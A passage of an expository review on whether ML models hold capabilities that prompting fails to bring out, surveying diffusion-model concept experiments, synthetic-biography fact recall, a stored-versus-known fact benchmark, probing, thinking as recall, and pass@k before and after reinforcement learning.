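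A further test examined what changed during the remaining 2,000 steps. The researchers replaced only the embedding module in earlier checkpoints with the one from the final checkpoint of the same run. If a patched model draws small blue circles when given a plain prompt, the earlier checkpoint could already draw them but could not yet interpret the request. The patch worked in some of the five runs, starting at about the same point in training as the other interventions, but did not work in others. The paper's main text limits the claim to runs whose final checkpoint could respond to plain prompts. This is reasonable, since a final module that cannot handle the request cannot help an earlier checkpoint do so.

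Even the successful patches may involve more than easier access. Park and colleagues suggest that the embedding module may separate the concepts and give each its own representation. If so, the last 2,000 steps improved how the model represents the request, which made it easier to use what the model could already draw. Whether this counts as better access or a better representation depends on which part of the model one means.

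### Faces, hats and smiles

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for features such as gender and hats. They withheld women with hats and trained on the other three combinations. When asked for a woman with a hat, the model mostly drew women without hats, and plain prompting still did not work when training ended at 2 million steps. Latent interventions began to produce women with hats at around 500,000 steps. The gap between what interventions and prompts could produce therefore lasted at least 1.5 million steps, and the experiment does not show whether more training would have closed it.

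A second CelebA experiment, which withheld images of smiling women, gave less clear results. The main text reports that the model turned away from concept memorisation and learned to generalise to the new combination. However, the appendix says that the researchers did not observe full generalisation by 2 million steps, and that the model moved towards one concept to the detriment of the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the turn occurs with photographs than that the model eventually succeeds in generalising.

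The turn itself is weaker evidence than it may appear. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, found similar curved paths in much simpler networks, whose only task was to output the same point they received as input. The training points formed one cluster per concept, each on its own axis, and the test point combined the clusters' coordinates. For a network with a single linear layer that starts from zero, their equations imply that after time *t* the network reproduces a share

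1 − e^(−*at*), with *a* = σ² + μ²/*s*,

of each coordinate. Here μ is the cluster's distance from the origin, which corresponds to the concept signal, σ² is the variance of the data along that axis, and *s* is the number of concepts. (This σ is not the concept signal above.) Take two concepts with distances of 1 and 2, and σ = 0.05 for both. At *t* = 1, the network reproduces 39% of the weaker concept's coordinate and 87% of the stronger one's. At *t* = 5, the shares are 92% and nearly 100%. The output first moves mostly along the stronger concept's axis and then bends towards the target.

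This network's path bends even though it has no embedding module or separate prompt that could lag behind. A bend alone therefore doesn't imply a hidden capability, and Park and colleagues' argument for one depends on the interventions. Yang and colleagues also found that the output of deeper networks can start towards the test point, turn back towards the strongest training cluster and only later return to the test point. They confirmed the effect in a diffusion model, whose accuracy on unseen combinations did not rise steadily. A model that seems to handle a new combination early in training may therefore do so only temporarily.

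### Steering with example images

In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, an independent group, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), found related gaps in different models. They trained models on pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The training data had 1,000 images of each of 54 combinations. They compared prompting with steering, which adds a constant vector inside the model while it generates an image.

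Unlike the blue direction, this vector came from example images of the target combination. The researchers kept the model's weights frozen and adjusted the vector until the model could best remove noise from those images. The vector can therefore carry information about the target that the model had not learned. When the model's training images never showed a square in front, prompting could not produce one there, but one form of steering did so more than half the time. The training images did include squares behind other shapes. The model may already have learned how to draw a complete square in front, or the vector may have supplied part of that information.

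Accuracy also fell as images with a particular concept became rarer, slowly at first and then quickly once they made up less than about 1% of the training set. When the researchers removed only one of the 54 combinations, plain prompting still produced it reliably. Park and colleagues' models had to infer one combination from three, so the long delay in their experiments may be partly due to how little evidence the models had that colour and size vary independently.

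Steering failed when captions left a property out. If no caption mentioned the colour of the rear shape, the model drew that colour correctly at about the rate expected by chance. Steering did little better, even though the vector came from images with the correct colour, so optimising a vector evidently isn't enough to produce any property at all. The same happened with faces from CelebA. When the captions mentioned neither gender nor hats, accuracy averaged about 25% over the four combinations, which is the rate expected by chance. The models could draw women in hats, and sometimes did, but neither method could make them do so on request. By Park and colleagues' definition, such a model still lacks the capability, because it can't change the concept when asked.

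*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports a way to combine concepts without assuming a fixed list of them. The method searches for regions where a pretrained diffusion model places high probability, then combines them to guide the generation of new images. The results support the view that models already encode some combinations absent from their training data, though the tests used combinations of known elements rather than entirely new concepts.

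### Facts that a model memorises but cannot retrieve

A similar experiment can be done with language models, using facts in text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a name, birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. In the simplest data set, each person had one six-sentence biography with the facts in a fixed order. They pretrained models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and then tested them on questions about the other half. Training had included no questions about the people in the test, so apart from lucky guesses, correct answers had to come from their biographies.

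The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to a fact, they predicted its first token correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the questions about new people correctly. More than half of that average came from birth dates, which always came first after the name. The models got those right 33% of the time. Using a larger model, with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes through the data, didn't solve the problem, and neither did trying a wide range of fine-tuning settings, but changing the biographies did.

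| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on questions about new people |
|---|---|
| One per person, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five rewordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The facts were the same in every row, so the difference comes from how the models stored them. Allen-Zhu and Li froze the pretrained models and trained linear classifiers on their last layer, with a small adjustment to the input layer. At several points in a biography, the classifiers predicted facts that the text had not yet mentioned. For models trained on one biography per person, accuracy on the employer stayed around 2%, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. For models trained on five reworded and reordered biographies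 per person, it was close to 100% from the first position tested, before the text had stated any fact about the person.

Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the first kind of model had learned the wrong association, something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta", instead of linking Anya Briar Forger to Meta. A second set of classifiers received only the person's name. How far such classifiers can be trusted depends on controls that a later section discusses, but here their accuracy closely tracked the models' accuracy on the questions.

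In the terms used earlier, the employer was available in the model's weights but not accessible from the name. The model retrieved it when given the preceding text of the biography, so a prompt that got the model to recite the whole biography might bring out the employer where a direct question could not. The models trained on varied text stored each fact with the person's name, and this better representation made the fact easier to access. The models trained without varied text had also stored nearly everything, but fine-tuning failed to bring most of it out, so a failure to elicit knowledge by fine-tuning does not show that a model lacks it.

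Training data about other people could also change how a model stored a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and the probes suggest that their facts had become more closely tied to their names. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Including questions in pretraining also helped: a model trained on single biographies together with questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. The same questions can therefore help far more while a model is still storing the facts than after it has finished, although the researchers used a high proportion of questions, four for every biography.

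### The route before the facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used a modified version of these biographies to track how a model learns. They generated a new text each time a person appeared, so no biography was repeated exactly, and they tested the model on sentence forms they had not used for that person in training, which rules out word-for-word memorisation. They also calculated the best loss a model could achieve using only how common each answer was, with no information about individuals. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

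Their standard model, with 44 million parameters outside its embeddings, learned in three phases. It first learned how common the different birthplaces, employers and other answers were, which quickly brought its loss to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long time before the model began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

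The model changed during the plateau even though its score did not. Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved its attention patterns at different stages. They then trained new models from scratch, each using the patterns from one of those stages in place of its own throughout training. Patterns from later in the plateau helped the new model learn faster, and with patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Some patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained network. The reference model's attention to the person's name when predicting a fact also increased during the plateau.

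This reverses the order in Park and colleagues' experiments, where a model could draw the right image before an ordinary request would produce it. Here, the model first built a route from the name to the answer, and learned most of the facts later. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this happens because, until attention connects the answer to the name, the corrections from a wrong answer spread over irrelevant words, and the network can't easily store the fact where it will later look for it. While the score is flat in this setting, the model is making progress on recall, but it probably doesn't have a store of facts that it can't yet access.

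The attention test doesn't fully establish this last point, because Zucchet and colleagues inserted the patterns into a new model to find out how quickly it would learn, rather than into an existing checkpoint to find out what it could already do, as Baherwani and colleagues did in the earlier experiments. Inserting the final attention patterns into a checkpoint from the middle of the plateau, without further training, would test more directly whether it had already stored some facts.

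The same account may partly explain the celebrity effect. People who appear often in the data may help the model build the recall route, which it can then use for everyone else. Uneven data shortened the plateau, but it also slowed the learning of facts about rarer people. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training on a small group first and then on everyone. A model's final score can therefore depend on when it learned to recall facts, as well as on which facts it saw.

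As the model began to learn facts, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. When the researchers fine-tuned it on new people, its performance on the people it already knew collapsed within a few hundred steps. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly damaged the stored facts rather than the model's access to them, because the attention patterns hardly changed and the main effects also appeared in a tiny network with no attention. Including some of the old data during fine-tuning reduced the eventual damage but did not prevent the initial drop. A fall in a score after fine-tuning can therefore reflect real forgetting, even though Harding and Sharadin have good reasons to think that training against harmful outputs usually leaves the underlying ability in place.

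### From toy data to large models

These experiments are convincing partly because the researchers could list the concepts in advance. Park and colleagues knew that the model neglected colour, and could find a direction for it by asking for a very blue circle. In a large language model, the missing ability may have no name and no single direction, and it is hard to show that the training text never included a particular combination. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often hierarchical or depend on relations between things, while the concepts they tested were a few independent properties with two values each.

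Limited tests on larger image models have given mixed results. Park and colleagues give examples in which overprompting helps the image generator Stable Diffusion combine concepts. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues steered a version of it with vectors based on 200 example images per concept. Steering improved the results for laboratory beakers, which the model often failed to draw, but it was unreliable for people walking left and in some images turned the person to the right. In a large collection that includes much of the model's training data, "walking" appears in more than 3.4 million captions, but "walking left" appears in only 431. This scarcity resembles the missing captions in the small models, but the researchers could not vary Stable Diffusion's training data to confirm the cause.

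The language experiments use biographies, which test only the recall of isolated facts. Zucchet and colleagues chose data in which no fact follows from any other so that reasoning could not affect the results. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a model learns the parts of a mathematical argument before it can assemble them. Allen-Zhu and Li got similar results with more natural biographies written by a language model, and they attribute large models' success at answering questions to the variety of text on the internet. If this is right, facts that appear rarely and always in the same form should be the most likely to be unretrievable. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that plateaus will also occur with natural text wherever a new circuit is the main obstacle to a task.

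*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) surveys unsolved questions about how neural networks work internally, including how to predict which apparently missing capabilities better prompting or fine-tuning could bring out. In the small models, researchers could answer this by trying interventions designed around a known concept, but for large models they first need a way to identify which concepts to look for.

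## Testing whether a fact is stored or merely hard to recall

Isolated facts are convenient for studying a large model's hidden abilities because encyclopedias already list what to test for. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" It may never have stored the answer, Oasis, or it may have stored it and failed to retrieve it from this question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed at Google Research that distinguishes these cases using only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

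Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions per fact. Two questions test storage, four test recall, and four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking. Thinking is text that a model writes before it answers, either because developers trained it to or because the prompt asks for it. The researchers collected eight answers to each question, about 4.5 million in all, and had another language model grade them.

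### Encoded facts and known facts

The two storage questions recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data. The first gives the model the Wikipedia text up to the answer and asks it to continue. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the text names three founding members and stops at "along with bassist", and the correct continuation is Bobby Paterson. The second keeps the passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question.

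The recall questions leave the passage out. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in casual wording. Two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band. For each question *q*, the grade is

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*),

where *c* and *i* are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers among the eight, leaving out vague or partial ones. A model passes if the grade is above 0.5.

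Calderon and colleagues say that a model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage questions without thinking, and that it knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. They argue that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, but that a model that really knows a fact should not depend on the wording or direction of the question. The combinations give five profiles.

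| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In the last profile, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts, guessed it, or stored it in a way that the storage questions missed. Fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but not encoded, and the researchers excluded them as probable noise.

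### What the models stored and recalled

The paper's abstract, text and captions give slightly different ranges for some results, so the percentages below come from its detailed results for each model.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
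| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. However, 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, were encoded but could not be recalled directly. Even with thinking, the models could not recall 11% and 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, now limits the factual accuracy of the strongest models they tested. But they chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so the 98% is weak evidence about obscure facts that never reached an encyclopedia.

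Google's open Gemma 3 models allow a comparison by size. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one, while recall failures rose from 13% to about a third. Recall failures became more common because the larger models had many more stored facts that they could fail to recall. Of the facts each model encoded, the smallest model recalled 6% directly, and the larger ones recalled 24%, 37% and 47% in order of size. These figures suggest that larger models get better at recalling what they store, although the researchers infer that larger models store more but do not necessarily recall it better.

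### How the scoring rules widen the gap

Part of the difference between encoded and known facts comes from requiring any one of two passes for the first and all of four for the second. Suppose a model passes each of the six questions independently with probability 0.8, so that the Wikipedia passage makes no difference at all. It then encodes

1 − 0.2² = 96%

of the facts and knows

0.8⁴ = 41%.

On their own, these two results would suggest that the model had stored nearly everything but could not retrieve more than half of it.

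Real questions about the same fact are not independent, since a model that can answer one wording can usually answer another. If a model always passed or failed all six together, the gap would disappear. If the questions were independent, Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rate of 98% would imply a pass rate of about 0.86 per question and a knowledge rate of 55%. The model directly knew 72%, which falls between these extremes. The two rules could therefore produce a gap as large as the one observed even if questions with and without the passage were equally hard. Calderon and colleagues found the same overall pattern with pass marks as high as 0.99, but raising the pass mark doesn't remove the any-or-all difference.

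The cleanest test of the passage's effect would compare the storage question that ends in a direct question with the same direct question asked alone. The published figures for GPT-5 allow a rougher check. Of the facts it had encoded, it passed all four recall questions for 65% and both direct questions for 82.9%. About half of its apparent recall problem therefore comes from also requiring it to answer in reverse. Even the remaining 17% of facts reflects a stricter standard for recall, which required passing both of two questions, while encoding required passing either of two.

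The "all" rule would matter less if wording had no effect. The researchers ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference between the formal and casual versions. But these tests compared overall success rates, which could be equal even if a model passed only the formal version of some facts and only the casual version of as many others. Under the definition, the model would know none of those facts.

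### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The passage, typically about 100 words long, could also inflate the encoding rate by letting a model work out facts it never stored. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues asked a language model to reject answers that a reader could guess from the text, such as "Iran" after a passage that gives a strait's name in Persian, and they kept only about 36% of the 33,709 candidate answers. They also did not allow thinking on the storage questions, which makes it harder to reason from clues.

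The passage surely still helps somewhat. One example that the researchers gave the filter as acceptable describes a song with a spoken part by "the horror actor". The answer is Vincent Price, and that description leaves far fewer candidates than the question of who speaks on the record. Such a clue may help a model retrieve what it has stored, as the category names did in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, or it may make a correct guess more likely.

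The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages rarely gave the answer to a weak model. A stronger model knows more about the world, so it can make better guesses. One could estimate how often it guesses correctly by giving it similar passages about events after its training ended or about invented people, since it cannot have stored those answers.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

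Calderon and colleagues tested which stored facts are hard to recall by comparing facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The researchers take the small gap in encoding and the large gap in recall as evidence that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to recall.

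The scoring rules also distort this comparison. If the questions were independent, pass rates of 0.93 for popular facts and 0.77 for rare ones would give encoding rates of 99.5% and 94.7%, and knowledge rates of 75% and 35%. The same drop in pass rate would appear as a 5-point gap in encoding and a 40-point gap in knowledge. The recall figures still show that the model answers questions about rare facts less reliably, but the larger gap in knowledge does not establish that retrieval is the cause. A model may also have stored a rare fact more weakly and still pass one of the storage questions.

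Comparing direct with reverse questions avoids the problem, because a model has to answer two out of two correctly in either direction. GPT-5 passed for 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direct form and 74% in the reverse form, and 12 of the 13 models did worse in reverse. Earlier researchers called this weakness the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot name A when asked what B is. The storage questions have the same answers as the direct questions, which could favour the direct form among encoded facts, but the gap remained when Calderon and colleagues included all facts.

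With multiple-choice questions, the gap disappeared. Nine models did better in reverse, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the association both ways but failed to recall it in reverse. Their result supports a weaker conclusion, because a model can answer these questions using only the forward association. When the options include Oasis, it can recall where Oasis first played and match this to the club in the question. The model has evidently stored a link from the band to the club, but it may not have stored one from the club to the band. Whether a missing reverse link is a failure of storage or of access depends on whether one counts the link as part of the representation. The synthetic biographies raised the same difficulty.

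### How much thinking recovers

The comparison between answers with and without thinking keeps the questions, the pass rules and each model's weights the same. Among the models trained to think, thinking recovered 42% to 64% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know, and only 4% to 19% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking therefore mostly helps a model find what it has stored, since reasoning from other facts should also help with facts it has not stored.

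But encoded facts start closer to a pass than facts the model did not encode. A model may be counted as not knowing an encoded fact because it missed one recall question out of four, whereas it has usually missed far more of the questions about a fact it did not encode. Even if thinking raised the chance of a correct answer equally on every question, it could still move many more encoded facts to a pass. The group of unencoded facts is also very small for the best models, with about 40 facts for Gemini 3 Pro.

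The consistency of the answers is better evidence. If thinking only made a model's answers more varied, one of the eight would be more likely to be right by luck, so more questions would have at least one correct answer but fewer would have nearly all correct. In most of the models trained to think, both outcomes became more common with thinking. In the three larger Gemma models, which think only when prompted, more questions had at least one correct answer but fewer had nearly all correct. Training may therefore be necessary for thinking to improve recall reliably, although the models also differ in size and in other parts of their training.

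Thinking narrowed the gap between rare and popular facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score by 20.1 points on rare encoded facts and 11.3 on popular ones. The researchers say that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest, but popular facts had much less room to improve. The model recovered about 73% of the popular facts it had missed and 55% of the rare ones. GPT-5 recovered similar shares of the facts it had missed on direct and reverse questions, about 70% and 73%.

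### Answers that a model can rank but does not produce

A model's hidden states offer another way to look for stored facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. If *A* is the set of correct answers to a question *q*, *B* is the set of plausible wrong ones and *S* is a rule that scores each answer, the model's knowledge is

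*K* = the share of pairs (*a*, *b*), with *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*, for which *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*).

A value of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one. The definition allows a fair comparison between what a model expresses and what it encodes, because only the scoring rule changes.

The researchers tried three external rules, which use the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of the output "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal rule is a linear probe that takes the hidden state for a question and answer together and predicts whether the answer is correct.

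The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, graded them with another model, and added the correct answer from the dataset if it had not appeared. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma's 1,000 samples included "Volvo", which counts as correct, but never the dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses", so the researchers added it. Pairing each of these two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs to rank.

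| Scoring rule | Top answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked answers better than every external rule for all three models and all four kinds of question. In relative terms, its average score was 40% higher than the best external rule's, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

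The size of this gap depends on the methods compared. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if the internal rule beats every possible external rule, but the study tried only three. Asking "True or false?" worked better than either production probability in every case, and it largely explains Llama's small gap. Another prompt might extract more knowledge. The probe also had an advantage over the external rules because it learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of this training, so the probe could not simply have memorised the answers, though probes have more general limits, discussed in a later section.

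When the model answered each question 1,000 times, all its answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. For 7.2% of all questions, the model also gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%. This evidence is stronger if there were many distinct wrong answers, because a random score would rank a single correct answer first one time in five against four wrong ones, but almost never against several hundred.

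If these cases are genuine, a failure to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts does not show that the model's hidden states contain no information about it. Such failures also limit how much the probe can improve accuracy. Accuracy was 21.2% when the model picked the most probable token at each step, and 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 samples. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, the probe reached 32.0%. This does not mean that the model could have answered 32% of the questions by itself, since the researchers supplied answers that it had failed to generate. Recognising an answer requires less than recalling it, as the multiple-choice results also suggest.

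### Why a simple fact can take thought

Thinking helps with mathematics by breaking a problem into steps, but a question about a band's first venue has no obvious steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how thinking could still help with such questions in *Thinking to Recall*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose thinking they could switch on or off without changing the weights. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a collection of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

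The researchers measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, for *k* up to 100. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and the advantage often grew with *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of *k*. Thinking did not help more on multi-step questions than on simple ones, though there were too few multi-step questions for a firm comparison. The gains therefore seem to come mostly from better recall, for which the researchers propose two mechanisms.

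They call the first a computational buffer. A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation before it answers. To test this separately from the content of the thoughts, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with thinking switched off, this raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching on a mode that training may have favoured. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, and results got worse beyond that.

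Filler never matched real thinking over the whole range of samples, but it came close on a single attempt. Ordinary thinking had an accuracy of 27.9% and 56.9% on the two question sets, according to figures elsewhere in the paper. If these figures are comparable with the filler results, filler produced about three-quarters of the gain from ordinary thinking on the first set and more than four-fifths on the second.

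The second mechanism is factual priming, in which a model generates related facts that make the answer easier to retrieve. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then switched thinking off again and gave it only the facts from its list, without the statement about the tenth king. It answered correctly, but when they replaced the facts with filler of similar length, it named the seventh king.

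The researchers repeated this test on both question sets. Lists of facts from the model's own thoughts raised pass@k well above the level reached with filler of similar length, whether thinking was on or off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full thoughts with a list worked as well as ordinary thinking, with far fewer tokens. The model had generated the facts itself, so the lists added no outside knowledge. But the researchers removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question, so the answer's name could remain elsewhere in a list. In those cases, the list may have helped by giving the model a candidate answer to recognise.

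Under either mechanism, the answer could have been stored all along, because the weights stayed the same. Both mechanisms also show why there is not always a sharp line between retrieving a fact and working it out. A model that recites nine kings to reach the tenth is using stored knowledge of a sequence, but it may not directly associate "tenth king of Nepal" with the name.

A model can also recall false facts while it thinks. Gekhman and colleagues checked the recalled facts with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, answers were correct 41.4% of the time after thoughts with only correct facts and 26.4% of the time after thoughts with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Among answers to the same question, those that followed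 false facts were still correct less often. Lines fitted to these success rates had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. Each rate came from as few as ten answers, and noise in such estimates can pull a slope below 1, so the true effect may be smaller.

Models may not use thinking to recall facts as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four models that think before answering on two collections of factual questions. They found that telling the models to think step by step improved recall over their default thinking, although the same instruction is unnecessary for mathematics. They also report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to recall its stored facts more reliably. The prompt result is direct evidence about access because the weights stayed the same, but the gains from reinforcement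 learning may include new knowledge.

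## Repeated sampling before and after reinforcement learning

A model can answer a factual question by recalling a name or a date, but to solve a competition problem it has to write a long solution and get every part right. Developers train models for this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training often at least doubles accuracy on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not, or only needs fewer tries to find solutions the base model could already find.

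### Many tries at one problem

To test this, researchers compare the two models' pass@k, the measure that the studies of factual recall also used. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time and reinforcement learning raises this to 40%.

| Number of tries | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
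|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The trained model is 40 times as likely as the base model to solve the problem on the first try, but with 256 tries the base model solves it nearly as often. On a test made up of such problems, training would greatly increase first-try accuracy without making any more problems solvable.

Nobody knows *p*, so researchers draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

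pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* samples that contain no correct answer. With 3 correct answers among 256 samples, the estimate of pass@64 is 0.58. Simply putting *p* = 3/256 into the earlier formula would give 0.53, and that shortcut comes out too low on average. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise, which makes the far end of the curve its noisiest part.

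### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison on a large scale. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, alongside versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The six tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 tries at each problem.

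The trained models were ahead on the first try, by nearly 30 points in some AIME comparisons. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, another mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems that include diagrams, although the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

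They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another. The following scores are percentages, and Omni-MATH here means 821 competition problems held out from the training set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
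| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The paper's summary, that base models consistently do better when *k* is large, is a little too strong for these results. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and at 256 tries all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500. Three also scored higher on the Omni-MATH problems, by less than a point. The table fits the more modest conclusion that a short training run left the set of solvable problems about the same size and a longer one shrank it.

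Training on correct answers can raise accuracy on the first try while lowering pass@k at large k, because both are averages over problems and training can help with some problems while hurting on others. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time. If the trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time, accuracy on the first try rises from 2% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to about 61%.

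The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained counterpart solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model had not solved.

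Yue and colleagues then measured how surprising the base model would find the trained model's solutions. Perplexity, the usual measure, is

exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | earlier text)),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. For two AIME problems, with 16 solutions to each, the trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as the base model's own more typical ones. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's repertoire. Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a few very unlikely choices. If 40 tokens in a 1,000-token solution each become ten times less likely, the perplexity rises by only about 10%, but the solution as a whole becomes 10⁴⁰ times less likely.

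Pass@k can detect when training expands what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every number of tries.

### Lucky guesses and flawed solutions

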